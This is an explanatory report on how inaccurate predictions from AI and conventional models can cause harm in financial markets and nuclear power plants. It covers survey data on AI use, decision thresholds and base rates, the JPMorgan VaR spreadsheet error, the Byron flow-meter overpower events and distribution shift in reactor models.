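# Inaccurate AI predictions in financial markets and nuclear power plants

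## Where AI predictions enter market and reactor decisions

An inaccurate AI prediction is an estimate by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is wrong by more than its user allowed for. Financial firms use AI to predict prices and estimate how much a portfolio could lose. Operators of nuclear power plants use it to find failing equipment early and to forecast how close the fuel will come to its heat limits. In both fields, a bad decision can do harm far beyond the organisation that makes it. Forced selling by one fund can push down prices for everyone, and a reactor without enough cooling can damage its fuel and, if further barriers fail, release radioactive material.

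A wrong estimate causes harm only if a person or machine acts on it and the checks before that action miss the error. Where a prediction enters a decision therefore matters about as much as its accuracy. In late 2026, predictions enter market and reactor decisions at rather different points.

### From a forecast to an action

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown quantity or event from data. Engineers can write the estimating rule by hand, as they did for a long time, or use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the rule to examples. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC), defines AI by this ability to learn from data or experience to do work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

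Take a model that estimates tomorrow's temperature in a pump bearing. Each past day *i* supplies a set of readings *x*ᵢ (vibration, load, oil pressure) and the temperature *y*ᵢ that followed. The model is a function *f* with adjustable internal numbers θ, and training is a search for the values of θ that make the average squared error small:

(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ; θ))²

A model's small error on its training data, the examples it learns from, is weak evidence that it will predict well, because a flexible enough function can memorise them. Developers therefore hold back other data and measure the error there. They usually test a trading model with a backtest, a run on past market data. These results hold only for conditions that resemble the test data. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of use and those in the training data a distribution shift. Some models stay fixed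 after training, but others keep updating from new data, so earlier tests of them measured a version that is no longer in use.

Many models produce a probability instead of a single value. Such a model is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten.

A forecast becomes a recommendation when someone weighs it against costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing a pump bearing costs $50,000 and a failure in service costs $2 million. Replacement is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 2.5%, because $2 million multiplied by that probability then exceeds $50,000. If a model estimates a 20% risk for a bearing whose true risk is 60%, the engineer still correctly replaces it. Another model might estimate 2% when the true risk is 4%, an error of only two points, and the engineer would leave in a bearing that should be replaced. Average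 accuracy, which vendors often quote, is a poor guide to how many decisions will be wrong, because the errors that change decisions tend to be near the threshold.

When an action is automatic, software compares the estimate with a threshold and stops the pump or sells the shares without anyone approving it first. The calculation may be the same as the one behind a recommendation, but people have less time to notice that the estimate makes no sense.

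Automatic action does not require AI. The three regulators use "automation" for a system that acts on rules fixed in advance, and "autonomy" for one that can respond to situations its designers did not program or anticipate. Automation is also common in markets. For example, a stop-loss order sells a share when its price falls to a level the owner chose beforehand, without using a forecast.

### Orders, liquidity and borrowed money

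Traders buy and sell by sending orders to an exchange. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and stays in the exchange's order book until someone takes the other side. A market order trades immediately at the best prices in the book.

Liquidity is the amount that people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Suppose an order book has buyers waiting for 1,000 shares at $100, 2,000 at $99 and 5,000 at $95. A market order to sell 500 shares goes through at $100. A market order to sell 8,000 instead uses up all the buy orders, at an average of about $96.63 a share, and leaves the last traded price 5% lower, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. Buyers can also cancel their orders at any moment before a trade, so liquidity can disappear within a minute.

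A fund that has borrowed to invest may have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money, borrows $40 million and buys $50 million of securities, and its lender limits its holdings to five times the fund's own money. If prices fall by 10%, the holdings are worth $45 million, the debt is still $40 million, and the fund's own stake has halved to $5 million. The lender then issues a margin call, a demand to restore the agreed ratio. The fund must either find $4 million in cash to pay down the debt or sell $20 million of its securities, almost half of what it owns, at whatever prices the order book then offers.

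A trader's model may forecast a security's price, and the program that carries out the trade may forecast how far its own order will move that price. The lender also uses a model to estimate how much the securities held as collateral could lose in value before it can sell them. It uses that estimate to set how much more than the loan the collateral must be worth. An error in the lender's model can therefore force sales by a fund that uses no AI.

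### Heat, cooling and the two systems that act on a reactor

A power reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium-235. Each fission releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Operators regulate this chain reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and in some designs also by adjusting the flow or chemistry of the water. In common designs, water carries heat away from the fuel, and steam drives a turbine. As long as the water removes heat as fast as the fuel produces it, temperatures hold steady. If the water removes heat too slowly, the fuel heats up, and so does its metal cladding, the first barrier around the radioactive material.

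Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive products of past fissions continue to decay. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is roughly 6 or 7% of the reactor's earlier power, or around 200 megawatts in a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat. It declines over hours and days, and operators or safety systems have to keep the fuel cool throughout.

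Two separate systems act on the plant. The control system keeps it running by making small, continual corrections to rod positions, water flow and pressure so that the plant stays near the power its operators want. The reactor protection system shuts it down. It compares measured values, such as neutron power, coolant pressure or water level, with fixed limits and inserts the rods if they cross those limits, which engineers call a trip. The three regulators use this system as their example of automation. The protection system uses current measurements and no forecasts, so a wrong forecast elsewhere in the plant does not change its limits. A forecast could still affect the reactor through the control system or, much earlier, through decisions on maintenance and fuel.

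### What financial firms let AI do

The best recent count of AI use in finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded said they use AI, up from 75% in 2024. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so the 11-point rise is a rough measure of growth. Firms had until 31 July to answer, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the results reflect AI use as of that summer.

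Most of the AI systems that financial firms use do not forecast prices. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, code or images, is 56% of the reported systems, and operations and IT make up about 31% of deployments. Use is also concentrated, with ten respondents accounting for 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, or most important to the business.

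The survey's figures on autonomy are the most relevant to the risk of a crash. The survey asked about AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin report that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even with planned deployments included.

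Another survey seems to contradict this. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys use "autonomy" differently. An agent that files documents without asking has some autonomy, but much less than one that may trade on the firm's account. The British survey's question is more useful for assessing market risk because it separates broad autonomy from decision support.

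Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, had reached a similar view before the survey. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", but added that this "could change quickly". She based the description on a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, so it is the industry's account of itself.

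The 2% is also a poor measure of how much trading already follows predictions automatically. Firms ran automatic trading programs long before anyone spoke of AI agents. If such a program sends orders by fixed rules but takes its price forecasts from a machine-learned model, its predictions can move money without a person approving each trade. A firm could run this kind of program and truthfully report that it has no agent with broad autonomy.

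### What reactor operators let AI do

Figures for reactors are less precise. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered the chance to use AI this year and that most had taken it, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. The products it describes are mainly for paperwork rather than for controlling reactors.

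The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Staff ask questions in plain language and receive answers that cite the source records. NIVA also finds past events at other plants that resemble the current problem. To teach the underlying model the industry's vocabulary and rules, the company started from 53 million public pages of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to a Russian account of the same magazine article, *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026). The technology has spread quickly. As recently as April 2025, The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025) described the same company's document search at Diablo Canyon in California as the first generative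 AI on site at an American plant.

Managing documents is an obvious first use for AI in nuclear plants. It takes up much of the cost of running a plant, Katya Le Blanc, a human factors scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, explained in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI*. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, does not expect AI to make operating decisions for a very long time, even though he has a commercial incentive to claim more.

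These assistants generate text by estimating which words should come next, and do not forecast anything about a reactor. Their typical error is a fluent but false statement, which can affect a decision in much the same way as a wrong forecast. An engineer who reads a false account of how another plant dealt with a sticking valve may treat her own valve wrongly. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes the purpose of NIVA as better-informed decisions and problem-solving, so people will act on its answers. A troubleshooting function, still in development in August, would connect those answers more directly to work on equipment.

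Other products do predict in the strict sense. In anomaly detection, a model learns how a plant's sensor readings normally move together, estimates what one sensor should show given the rest, and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs from that estimate by more than a set threshold. Predictive maintenance also estimates when a part will fail. In both, the threshold is hard to choose because setting it high enough to avoid overwhelming staff with false alarms can leave a real fault undetected.

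Nuclearn (2026), a supplier of AI software to nuclear utilities, launched a product in July that combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to diagnose equipment faults and sort real alarms from nuisance ones. The company says that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster. It did not report the number of missed faults or wrong diagnoses, which is needed to judge the product. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have built PRO-AID, a system with a similar aim. According to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, it monitors a plant in real time, diagnoses faults with a form of automated reasoning, and uses a language model to explain to staff what seems to be wrong.

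ThermalLimits.ai, from Blue Wave AI Labs, is probably the AI forecasting tool most directly concerned with reactor fuel. It predicts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, where water boils inside the reactor vessel. These limits cap the power that any part of the fuel may produce, so that the cladding does not overheat. Engineers plan the fuel arrangement and rod movements months ahead using calculated margins to the limits, but the margins that the plant's monitoring system later shows can differ from the plan. If the plan overestimated the margins, operators may have to reduce power or move rods, and if it underestimated them, the utility has bought fuel it did not need. Predicting the later readings more accurately saves money in both cases. *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave an innovation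 award to Blue Wave and the utilities Constellation and Southern Nuclear, which developed the tool together. The award is a sign of industry interest but provides little information about the size of the tool's errors.

None of these products moves a control rod, but some plans would give AI a larger role. In August, Nuclearn (2026) and GSE Solutions, a maker of training simulators for plant operators, announced work on AI decision support for operators that would draw on simulator data. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA are preparing PROMETHEUS, which the trade magazine POWER describes as a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The US Department of Energy has spoken of human intervention below 5% in normal operation. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told 404 Media that this ambition, together with AI-generated safety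 analysis, amounts to a concerted move away from human control. Commercial plants do not run this way today.

### Sorting uses by consequence and autonomy

Uses of AI in nuclear power range from document search to autonomous reactors. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort these uses by how serious an AI failure would be for safety or security and by how much the AI does without people. Each factor has two levels, which gives four regions. The regulators offer the scheme as one way to think about risk and don't claim that it measures risk.

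They drew it only for nuclear facilities. The market column below and the placement of NIVA are this report's own extensions and have no regulator's authority.

| Region | Failure and autonomy | A reactor use | A market use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minor failure, people decide | NIVA finds past events at other plants | A model summarises company accounts for an analyst |
| Two | Minor failure, the machine acts | A program cuts turbine maintenance tasks without approval | A program trades small orders in a heavily traded share, under a tight cap |
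| Three | Serious failure, people decide | A tool helps engineers design or maintain a safety system | A model estimates possible losses, and a bank's risk committee sets borrowing limits from them |
| Four | Serious failure, the machine acts | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms | An agent trades large borrowed positions without approval |

The regulators themselves suggested the reactor uses in regions three and four. In region three, people have time to verify an output before acting on it, but an error they miss could remain unnoticed in a safety system, so CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC ask for a robust verification process. In region four, a person might be able to check the output in principle, but not in time, so either the AI has to work or a more reliable system has to limit the harm when it doesn't. Thermal-limit forecasts probably belong in region three when a core plan depends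 on them, although monitoring during operation gives a second chance to catch a bad forecast.

The turbine entry adapts a warning that the regulators attach to the two lower regions. In their example, an AI system studies maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant and identifies tasks the operator could drop. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip unnecessarily more often, and the reactor then trips too. Each reactor trip is a demand on the protection system. If that system fails once in ten thousand demands, doubling the demands doubles the expected number of failures, even though the protection system is unchanged and uses no AI. Owners can therefore place an AI use in too low a region if they consider only its first consequence, which in this example appears to be financial.

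The scheme is also harder to apply to markets, because the right region for a trading program can depend on what other firms are running, which its owner cannot see. At a reactor, the seriousness of a failure depends largely on what the component does in that plant, which the operator can study. A trading program that sells 500 shares by mistake is harmless on its own, and its owner would reasonably put it in region two. But if a thousand firms run programs that react to the same signal in the same minute, their combined sell orders may exceed what the buyers in the order book will take.

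## How a wrong prediction becomes a disaster

A forecast that makes one firm sell 500 shares by mistake and a forecast that starts a crash can contain exactly the same error. What differs is what happens after the model produces its number. The argument for concern about inaccurate predictions therefore has four premises:

1. The model is wrong in a case that matters.
2. The error leads a person or machine to take a harmful action, or to leave out a necessary one.
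3. No person and no independent limit stops the mistake in time.
4. The harm is large, or it spreads to others.

A wrong prediction causes a disaster only if someone acts on it, the checks fail to stop the error, and the harm spreads. Few people dispute that models are sometimes wrong and that people sometimes act on their errors, so disagreement about the danger is mostly about whether the checks work and how far the harm would spread.

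Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose a model is wrong in an important case once in every 1,000 forecasts, and half of those errors lead to a harmful decision. Checks fail to stop one in 20 of these decisions, and one in 50 of the decisions that get through does large harm. The chance of a disaster is then

1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 2 million per forecast.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of a failure given the failures before it. A reviewer may catch 19 out of 20 bad decisions in general, but if she relies on the same faulty sensor the model used, she may catch none of the errors it causes. For those errors the 1/20 becomes 1, and the chance of disaster rises twentyfold, to 1 in 100,000, with no change in the model's accuracy.

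### Kinds of error

One model can be much more dangerous than another with the same average error. For example, suppose two instruments estimate the temperature of a pump bearing. The first always reads 2 degrees low, while the second reads 2 degrees low half the time and 2 degrees high the other half. Training usually tries to reduce the average squared error, which is 4 for both. The first instrument's error is called bias because it is always in the same direction, while the second's is random. An engineer who averages 100 independent readings from the second instrument will typically be within about 0.2 degrees of the truth. Averaging 100 readings from the first will still give her an estimate that is 2 degrees too low, and will probably make her more confident in it.

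Poor calibration is an error in stated probabilities. A model can rank every bearing in a plant correctly by risk and still give each one a fifth of its true chance of failing. Engineers can use the ranking to decide which bearing to inspect first, but the probabilities are too low to rely on when deciding whether any of them needs replacing.

A model that only decides whether to raise an alarm can raise one when there is no fault (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a missed event). Average accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts both mistakes equally. Expected loss multiplies the probability of each mistake by the loss it causes and adds the results, so a rare mistake can count for more than a common one if it causes a large enough loss.

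### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives false alarms on 1% of normal readings. One reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault, a proportion that statisticians call the base rate. In a million readings the detector would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal reading | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

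Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1%. Many people would expect the share to be near 99%, because they confuse the chance of an alarm given a fault with the chance of a fault given an alarm. Normal readings outnumber faults so heavily that a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The alarm still raises the probability of a fault from 0.01% to about 1%. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, about half the readings on which both raised an alarm would be real faults. The second detector would add almost nothing if both misread the same harmless vibration.

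The same arithmetic applies to a model that warns of market crashes. If a crash happens on one trading day in 2,500, about once a decade, a model with these error rates would give 25 false warnings for each real one. A fund that sold everything at each warning would pay for 25 needless sales and might well switch the model off before the crash came.

Average accuracy is especially misleading here. A program that never raises an alarm is right on 99.99% of the plant readings, while the detector is right on only 99%. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed fault does 1,000, then over 10,000 readings the silent program does 1,000 units of harm by missing the one fault. The detector does about 100 units through false alarms and is expected to do another 10 because of its 1% chance of missing the fault, so the less accurate system does about one-ninth as much harm.

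### When to act on a probability

The same costs determine how likely a fault must be before someone should act. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

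*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For the pump bearing discussed earlier, where a miss costs $1.95 million more than a timely replacement, the rule gives the same 2.5% threshold.

If missing a real problem is 1,000 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, an alarm is worth investigating when its chance of being real is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is therefore well worth investigating, even though 99 in 100 such alarms are false.

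Suppose a model estimates the probability of a fault at 0.05% when it is actually 0.5%. Using the model's estimate, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5 and acting has an expected cost of about 1, so the operator does nothing. At the true probability, doing nothing has an expected cost of 5, while acting still costs about 1. An error of less than half a percentage point has therefore led the operator to choose the option with about five times the expected cost.

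Overestimating the risk does much less harm than underestimating it. If the model reported 0.5% when the truth was 0.05%, the operator would act needlessly and lose about 0.5 units compared with the best choice. With the opposite error, the operator would lose about 4. When underestimating does this much harm, an estimate that deliberately leans towards caution can be better than one that errs equally in both directions.

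The rule's threshold depends on whose losses are counted. A bank that counts only its own might set the cost of a miss at 1,000 and act when the probability of failure reaches 0.1%. If the failure would also cost other firms 9,000, the threshold for the economy as a whole is about 0.01%, so the bank will often act too late, even with a perfectly calibrated model. The rule also treats a small certain loss as equal to a tiny chance of ruin with the same average cost. Many people reject that for disasters, which is one reason to add fixed limits that nobody may exceed, whatever the expected savings.

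### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its chief investment office made the trades, and one of the models that measured their risk was wrong. The model ran on spreadsheets, and no AI was involved.

The model estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should not exceed on most days. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure the size of that larger loss, which could be $101 million or $5 billion. Banks set limits on VaR, so an estimate that is too low lets traders take more risk than the bank meant to allow.

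JPMorgan changed its VaR model during the period of the losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* (2012). The new spreadsheet calculated how far default rates had moved from one day to the next. The modeller had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the intended result was 1 divided by 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 divided by 5, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every movement, a bias that more data would not have averaged out.

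JPMorgan's own model reviewers had warned that the manual spreadsheet process was "error prone", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). Staff copied and pasted data into the spreadsheets without enough quality control.

The bank's own report gave the bad formula only "a portion of the blame" for the $6 billion loss, in the words of Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). Even that may overstate the formula's role, since the bank had reason to blame a formula rather than its managers. A US Senate subcommittee found that the portfolio had broken its risk limits many times, and that staff had routinely reported this to management. The breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit", according to a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Traders, risk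 staff and analysts also attacked the existing risk measures as too pessimistic and proposed changes that would lower them.

A correct VaR figure would probably have produced more breaches, but the managers' record suggests they would have ignored those too. The wrong figure mattered mainly because it removed a warning that people already wanted gone. Investment Executive's *JPMorgan misled investors, regulators* reports that the subcommittee also accused the office of misstating the value of its trades to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, and a spreadsheet error cannot explain that.

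Losses can keep growing after an error is found if the position is too large to sell quickly. Bloomberg News reported on 5 April 2012 that a JPMorgan trader had built a large position that would be hard to sell, and regulators then asked for more information. The portfolio lost $415 million on the first trading day after the reports, according to FA Magazine's *JPMorgan Misled Investors, Dodged Regulators, Senate Report Says*. On 10 May the bank disclosed losses of more than $2 billion, a figure that later roughly tripled.

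JPMorgan had enough capital to absorb the loss and kept paying the firms on the other side of its trades, which gained what the bank lost, so the loss did not become a wider crisis. A fund that had borrowed four-fifths of its money could have collapsed after a proportionally similar mistake, leaving its lenders with losses.

### Flow meters at Byron and Braidwood

A wrong reading was much more clearly the cause at Byron and Braidwood, two nuclear stations in Illinois that Exelon operated, with two reactors each. Between 2000 and 2003, both Byron reactors at times ran above their licensed maximum power because a flow meter read too low. The meter was a conventional ultrasonic one that didn't use AI.

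Operators of such reactors cannot read the total heat output directly from a single sensor. They calculate it from the feedwater, the water that enters the steam generators and boils:

heat output ≈ feedwater flow × heat gained by each kilogram of water.

If the flow measurement is 2% too low, the calculated power is also about 2% too low. Plants normally measure the flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the pressure drop depends on the flow. Deposits can build up in a venturi and distort its reading, and the plant may run below its permitted power without the operators knowing. Exelon used an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow to correct the venturi readings and recover the lost output.

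Crossflow sends two ultrasonic beams across the pipe and times how long swirls in the water take to travel between them. Engineers divided the flow it measured by the venturi's reading to get a correction factor, then multiplied later venturi readings by that factor. At Byron, pressure pulses in the pipes contaminated the signal and made the travel time look too long, so the water seemed slower than it was. A factor of about 0.974 turns a true power of 102.6% into a calculated 100%. The operators raised power until the calculation showed 100%, as they were supposed to.

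The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned in late 2002 that the meters' accuracy was in question, according to its *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004). In August 2003, engineers at Byron's Unit 1 compared the flow in the main feedwater pipe with the sum of the flows in the four pipes it supplies. The two should have agreed to within 0.70%, but they differed by 1.572%. Exelon cut power on both units and went back to the uncorrected venturi readings.

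The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003) gave first estimates that Unit 1 had exceeded its limit by about 1.5% and Unit 2 by about 0.6%. Both were too low. Exelon had checked one ultrasonic meter against another on the main pipe and assumed that the main-pipe meter was right. A later test with a radioactive tracer showed that this meter also read low and that the old venturis had been accurate. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) put the worst cases at 2.62% for Unit 1 and 1.88% for Unit 2. At the plant's later licence limit of 3,586.6 megawatts, 2.62% is about 94 megawatts of extra heat.

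There had been other signs. According to a Westinghouse bulletin from September 2003, the correction factor should normally change by less than about 0.3% between calibrations, but at the affected plants it had moved by up to about 1%. Byron's reactors also seemed to behave differently from the nearly identical reactors at Braidwood. *Synopsis of PORC Review of FW Tracer Test Results*, a February 2004 plant review, reports that those differences disappeared once engineers used the venturi readings. The meter caused the excess power, but it lasted up to three years largely because of human failings. *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info* (King, 2006), an email between NRC engineers, quotes the agency's finding that the operator "missed several opportunities" to notice the excess power. Exelon itself named a "lack of questioning attitude" as a contributing cause.

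The reading was wrong, operators acted on it, and no check stopped them for a long time, but no large harm followed, so only three of the four premises held. US rules normally require engineers to show that the emergency cooling would cope with a loss of coolant at 102% of licensed power, to allow for small errors in measuring power. Unit 2 stayed within that allowance, but Unit 1 exceeded it, so Westinghouse and Exelon's fuel engineers repeated the safety analyses at 102.62% plus another 2% for measurement error. Exelon reported that the results still met every acceptance criterion.

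The company and its supplier had an obvious interest in that answer, but the regulator's own staff reached a similar view of the wider problem. NRC (2007) explained that small excesses of this kind only slightly worsen the calculated consequences of an accident, because the analyses contain other cautious assumptions and their results stay some way below the limits. Byron had no accident that tested this margin while it was running too hot.

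Other plants had used the same meter to justify a smaller margin. The NRC reported that 13 of the 30 American reactors with Crossflow in early 2004 had relied on it to obtain a higher licensed power. An operator that can show its power measurement is accurate to 0.5% may reduce the 2% allowance to 0.5% and raise its licensed power by the other 1.5%. An error of 2.62% took Byron's Unit 1 about 0.6 points above the power in the standard analysis. The same error would have taken a reactor with the smaller allowance about 2.1 points above it. Better forecasts of thermal limits can similarly let utilities plan cores with less spare margin. If a forecast is then less accurate than claimed, there is less margin to absorb its errors.

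In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses. One reason was that the supplier had assumed a laboratory calibration would hold in a plant's pipes, where the flow and the noise could both differ from those in the laboratory.

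## Reactor conditions missing from the training data

Machine-learned models have the same problem as Byron's conventional flow meters when conditions at the plant differ from those in the training data. This difference, called distribution shift, can be in the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcome, or both.

A model predicts an outcome, *y*, from inputs, *x*. Its training data reflect how often different inputs occur, *p*(*x*), and how likely each outcome is given the inputs, *p*(*y* | *x*). For the model that predicts a pump bearing's temperature from vibration, load and oil pressure, *p*(*x*) changes if the plant starts running the pump at a higher load than any in the training data. If staff switch to a thinner oil, the readings may look ordinary, but *p*(*y* | *x*) has changed because the same readings now correspond to a hotter bearing.

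New inputs are easier to detect than a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because software can compare today's load with the loads in the training data before anyone acts on the prediction. A changed relation may not show in the inputs, and may be detectable only when the outcomes arrive. The relation changed at Byron, where a given travel time corresponded to faster water in the plant than in the laboratory.

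A model's average accuracy can also hide the effect of a shift. Suppose a model is badly wrong in one of every 1,000 forecasts during normal operation and in half of its forecasts during accidents, and that one forecast in a million is made during an accident. Its overall error rate is still almost exactly 1 in 1,000. An estimate of the chance of a disaster during an accident should start from the model's error rate during accidents, which is one half.

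### Few measurements of the worst damage

Neutrons that strike the steel parts inside a reactor knock atoms out of place. Over years, the gaps those atoms leave can gather into tiny cavities, making the steel swell and become more brittle. Engineers need to predict this effect, called void swelling, to decide how long a part can stay in service.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction*, Kim and Yang (2026) trained a random forest on published measurements from irradiated steels. The inputs were the radiation dose and type, the temperature, the gas concentration and the amounts of 14 elements in the steel. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the training samples into small groups by their inputs, then predicts that a new sample will have the average outcome of the group it falls into. The dataset had only 311 samples. Kim and Yang used 80% of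 them to fit the model, 10% to calibrate its uncertainty and 10% to test it.

The model fit the data well overall, with an R² of 0.727, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points of swelling. But most of the steels in the dataset had swollen by less than 5%, and errors grew sharply above 15%. For one stainless steel, after an extreme dose, the model predicted 22.6% swelling, but the measured value was 38.2%. For another, with unusually high chromium, it predicted 4.5%, but the measured value was 17.9%.

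The smaller of these two errors is probably more dangerous, because an engineer who reads a prediction of 22.6% already knows the part is badly swollen, while 4.5% looks mild. Both predictions were too low, partly because a forest averages outcomes from its training data. It cannot predict more swelling than the largest value in that data, and its predictions for extreme cases tend to be too close to the middle. Long irradiation experiments are expensive, so there is the least data on the most severe damage.

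### From heated tubes to fuel rods

Critical heat flux is the rate of heat flow at which boiling stops cooling a surface well, and the main worry in predicting it is a changed relation. Below that rate, bubbles carry heat away from the fuel cladding. Above it, steam covers the cladding or the film of water on it dries out, and the metal heats up quickly. Engineers use predictions of critical heat flux to decide how much power the fuel may produce, so too high a prediction could lead them to allow too much power.

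Most of the measurements come from single tubes with uniform heating. The NRC has published 24,579 of them, from experiments spanning more than 60 years. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, organised a benchmark so developers could compare models on the same data. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark includes blind-test data and that a second phase will add more complex shapes and heating patterns.

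In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that predicts the tube data with a typical error of 10.1%, compared with 36% for the standard look-up table. Both figures use a measure that gives large errors extra weight. However, they split the measurements from each source between the training and test sets, so the test didn't measure how well the network would predict results from an experiment missing from its training data.

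Testing a fault diagnosis method only on familiar systems can overstate how well it will work on others. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) compares a method's results on familiar programs and on programs missing from the training data. Balanced accuracy, the average success rate across the types of fault, was 0.190 lower on the unfamiliar programs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gap came from patterns particular to each program. A reactor diagnosis model could similarly fit patterns in one plant's sensors that don't apply at another. The same problem arises with machine bearings. *UniFault* (2025) notes that many diagnosis methods assume training and test data come from the same distribution, although sensors, sampling rates and operating conditions vary in practice.

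*Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) took models trained on tube data and tested them, without retraining, on measurements from square bundles of 9 to 25 rods. Reactor fuel is also a bundle of rods. This is a much harder test because water crosses between the channels around the rods, mixes, and passes the grids that hold the rods apart. The same local pressure, flow and steam content can therefore go with a different critical heat flux than in a tube.

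The models generally transferred well and beat the traditional methods across most bundle shapes and operating conditions. This is good evidence that a model can still work well after a distribution shift. However, the bundles were small compared with a common fuel assembly for pressurised water reactors, which has a 17-by-17 grid.

The most accurate model on tubes did not perform best on bundles. It had an average error of 8.3% on tubes, and one of its inputs was the tube's heated length, which gives some indication of what happened to the water upstream. A version without that input had an average error of 12.7% on tubes but the best overall results on bundles. Heated length is a weaker clue when heating is uneven and water arrives from neighbouring channels.

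### Learning about accidents from a simulator

Experimenters can heat bundles of rods in a laboratory, but they cannot collect data from thousands of real meltdowns, so developers of accident models use simulators. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes several fault-diagnosis models trained or tested on output from RELAP5, a program that simulates reactor cooling, or from a simulator of a pressurised water reactor. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, recommends using a virtual plant to identify unknown anomalies as well, which would make models depend even more on the simulator.

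A model trained on simulator output inherits the simulator's errors, and testing it on more simulator runs cannot reveal them. Suppose a simulator calculates a peak fuel temperature of 1,100°C for an accident in which the real fuel would reach 1,250°C. A model that reproduces the simulator's results to within 5 degrees will appear accurate in testing, but its prediction for the accident will be about 150 degrees too low.

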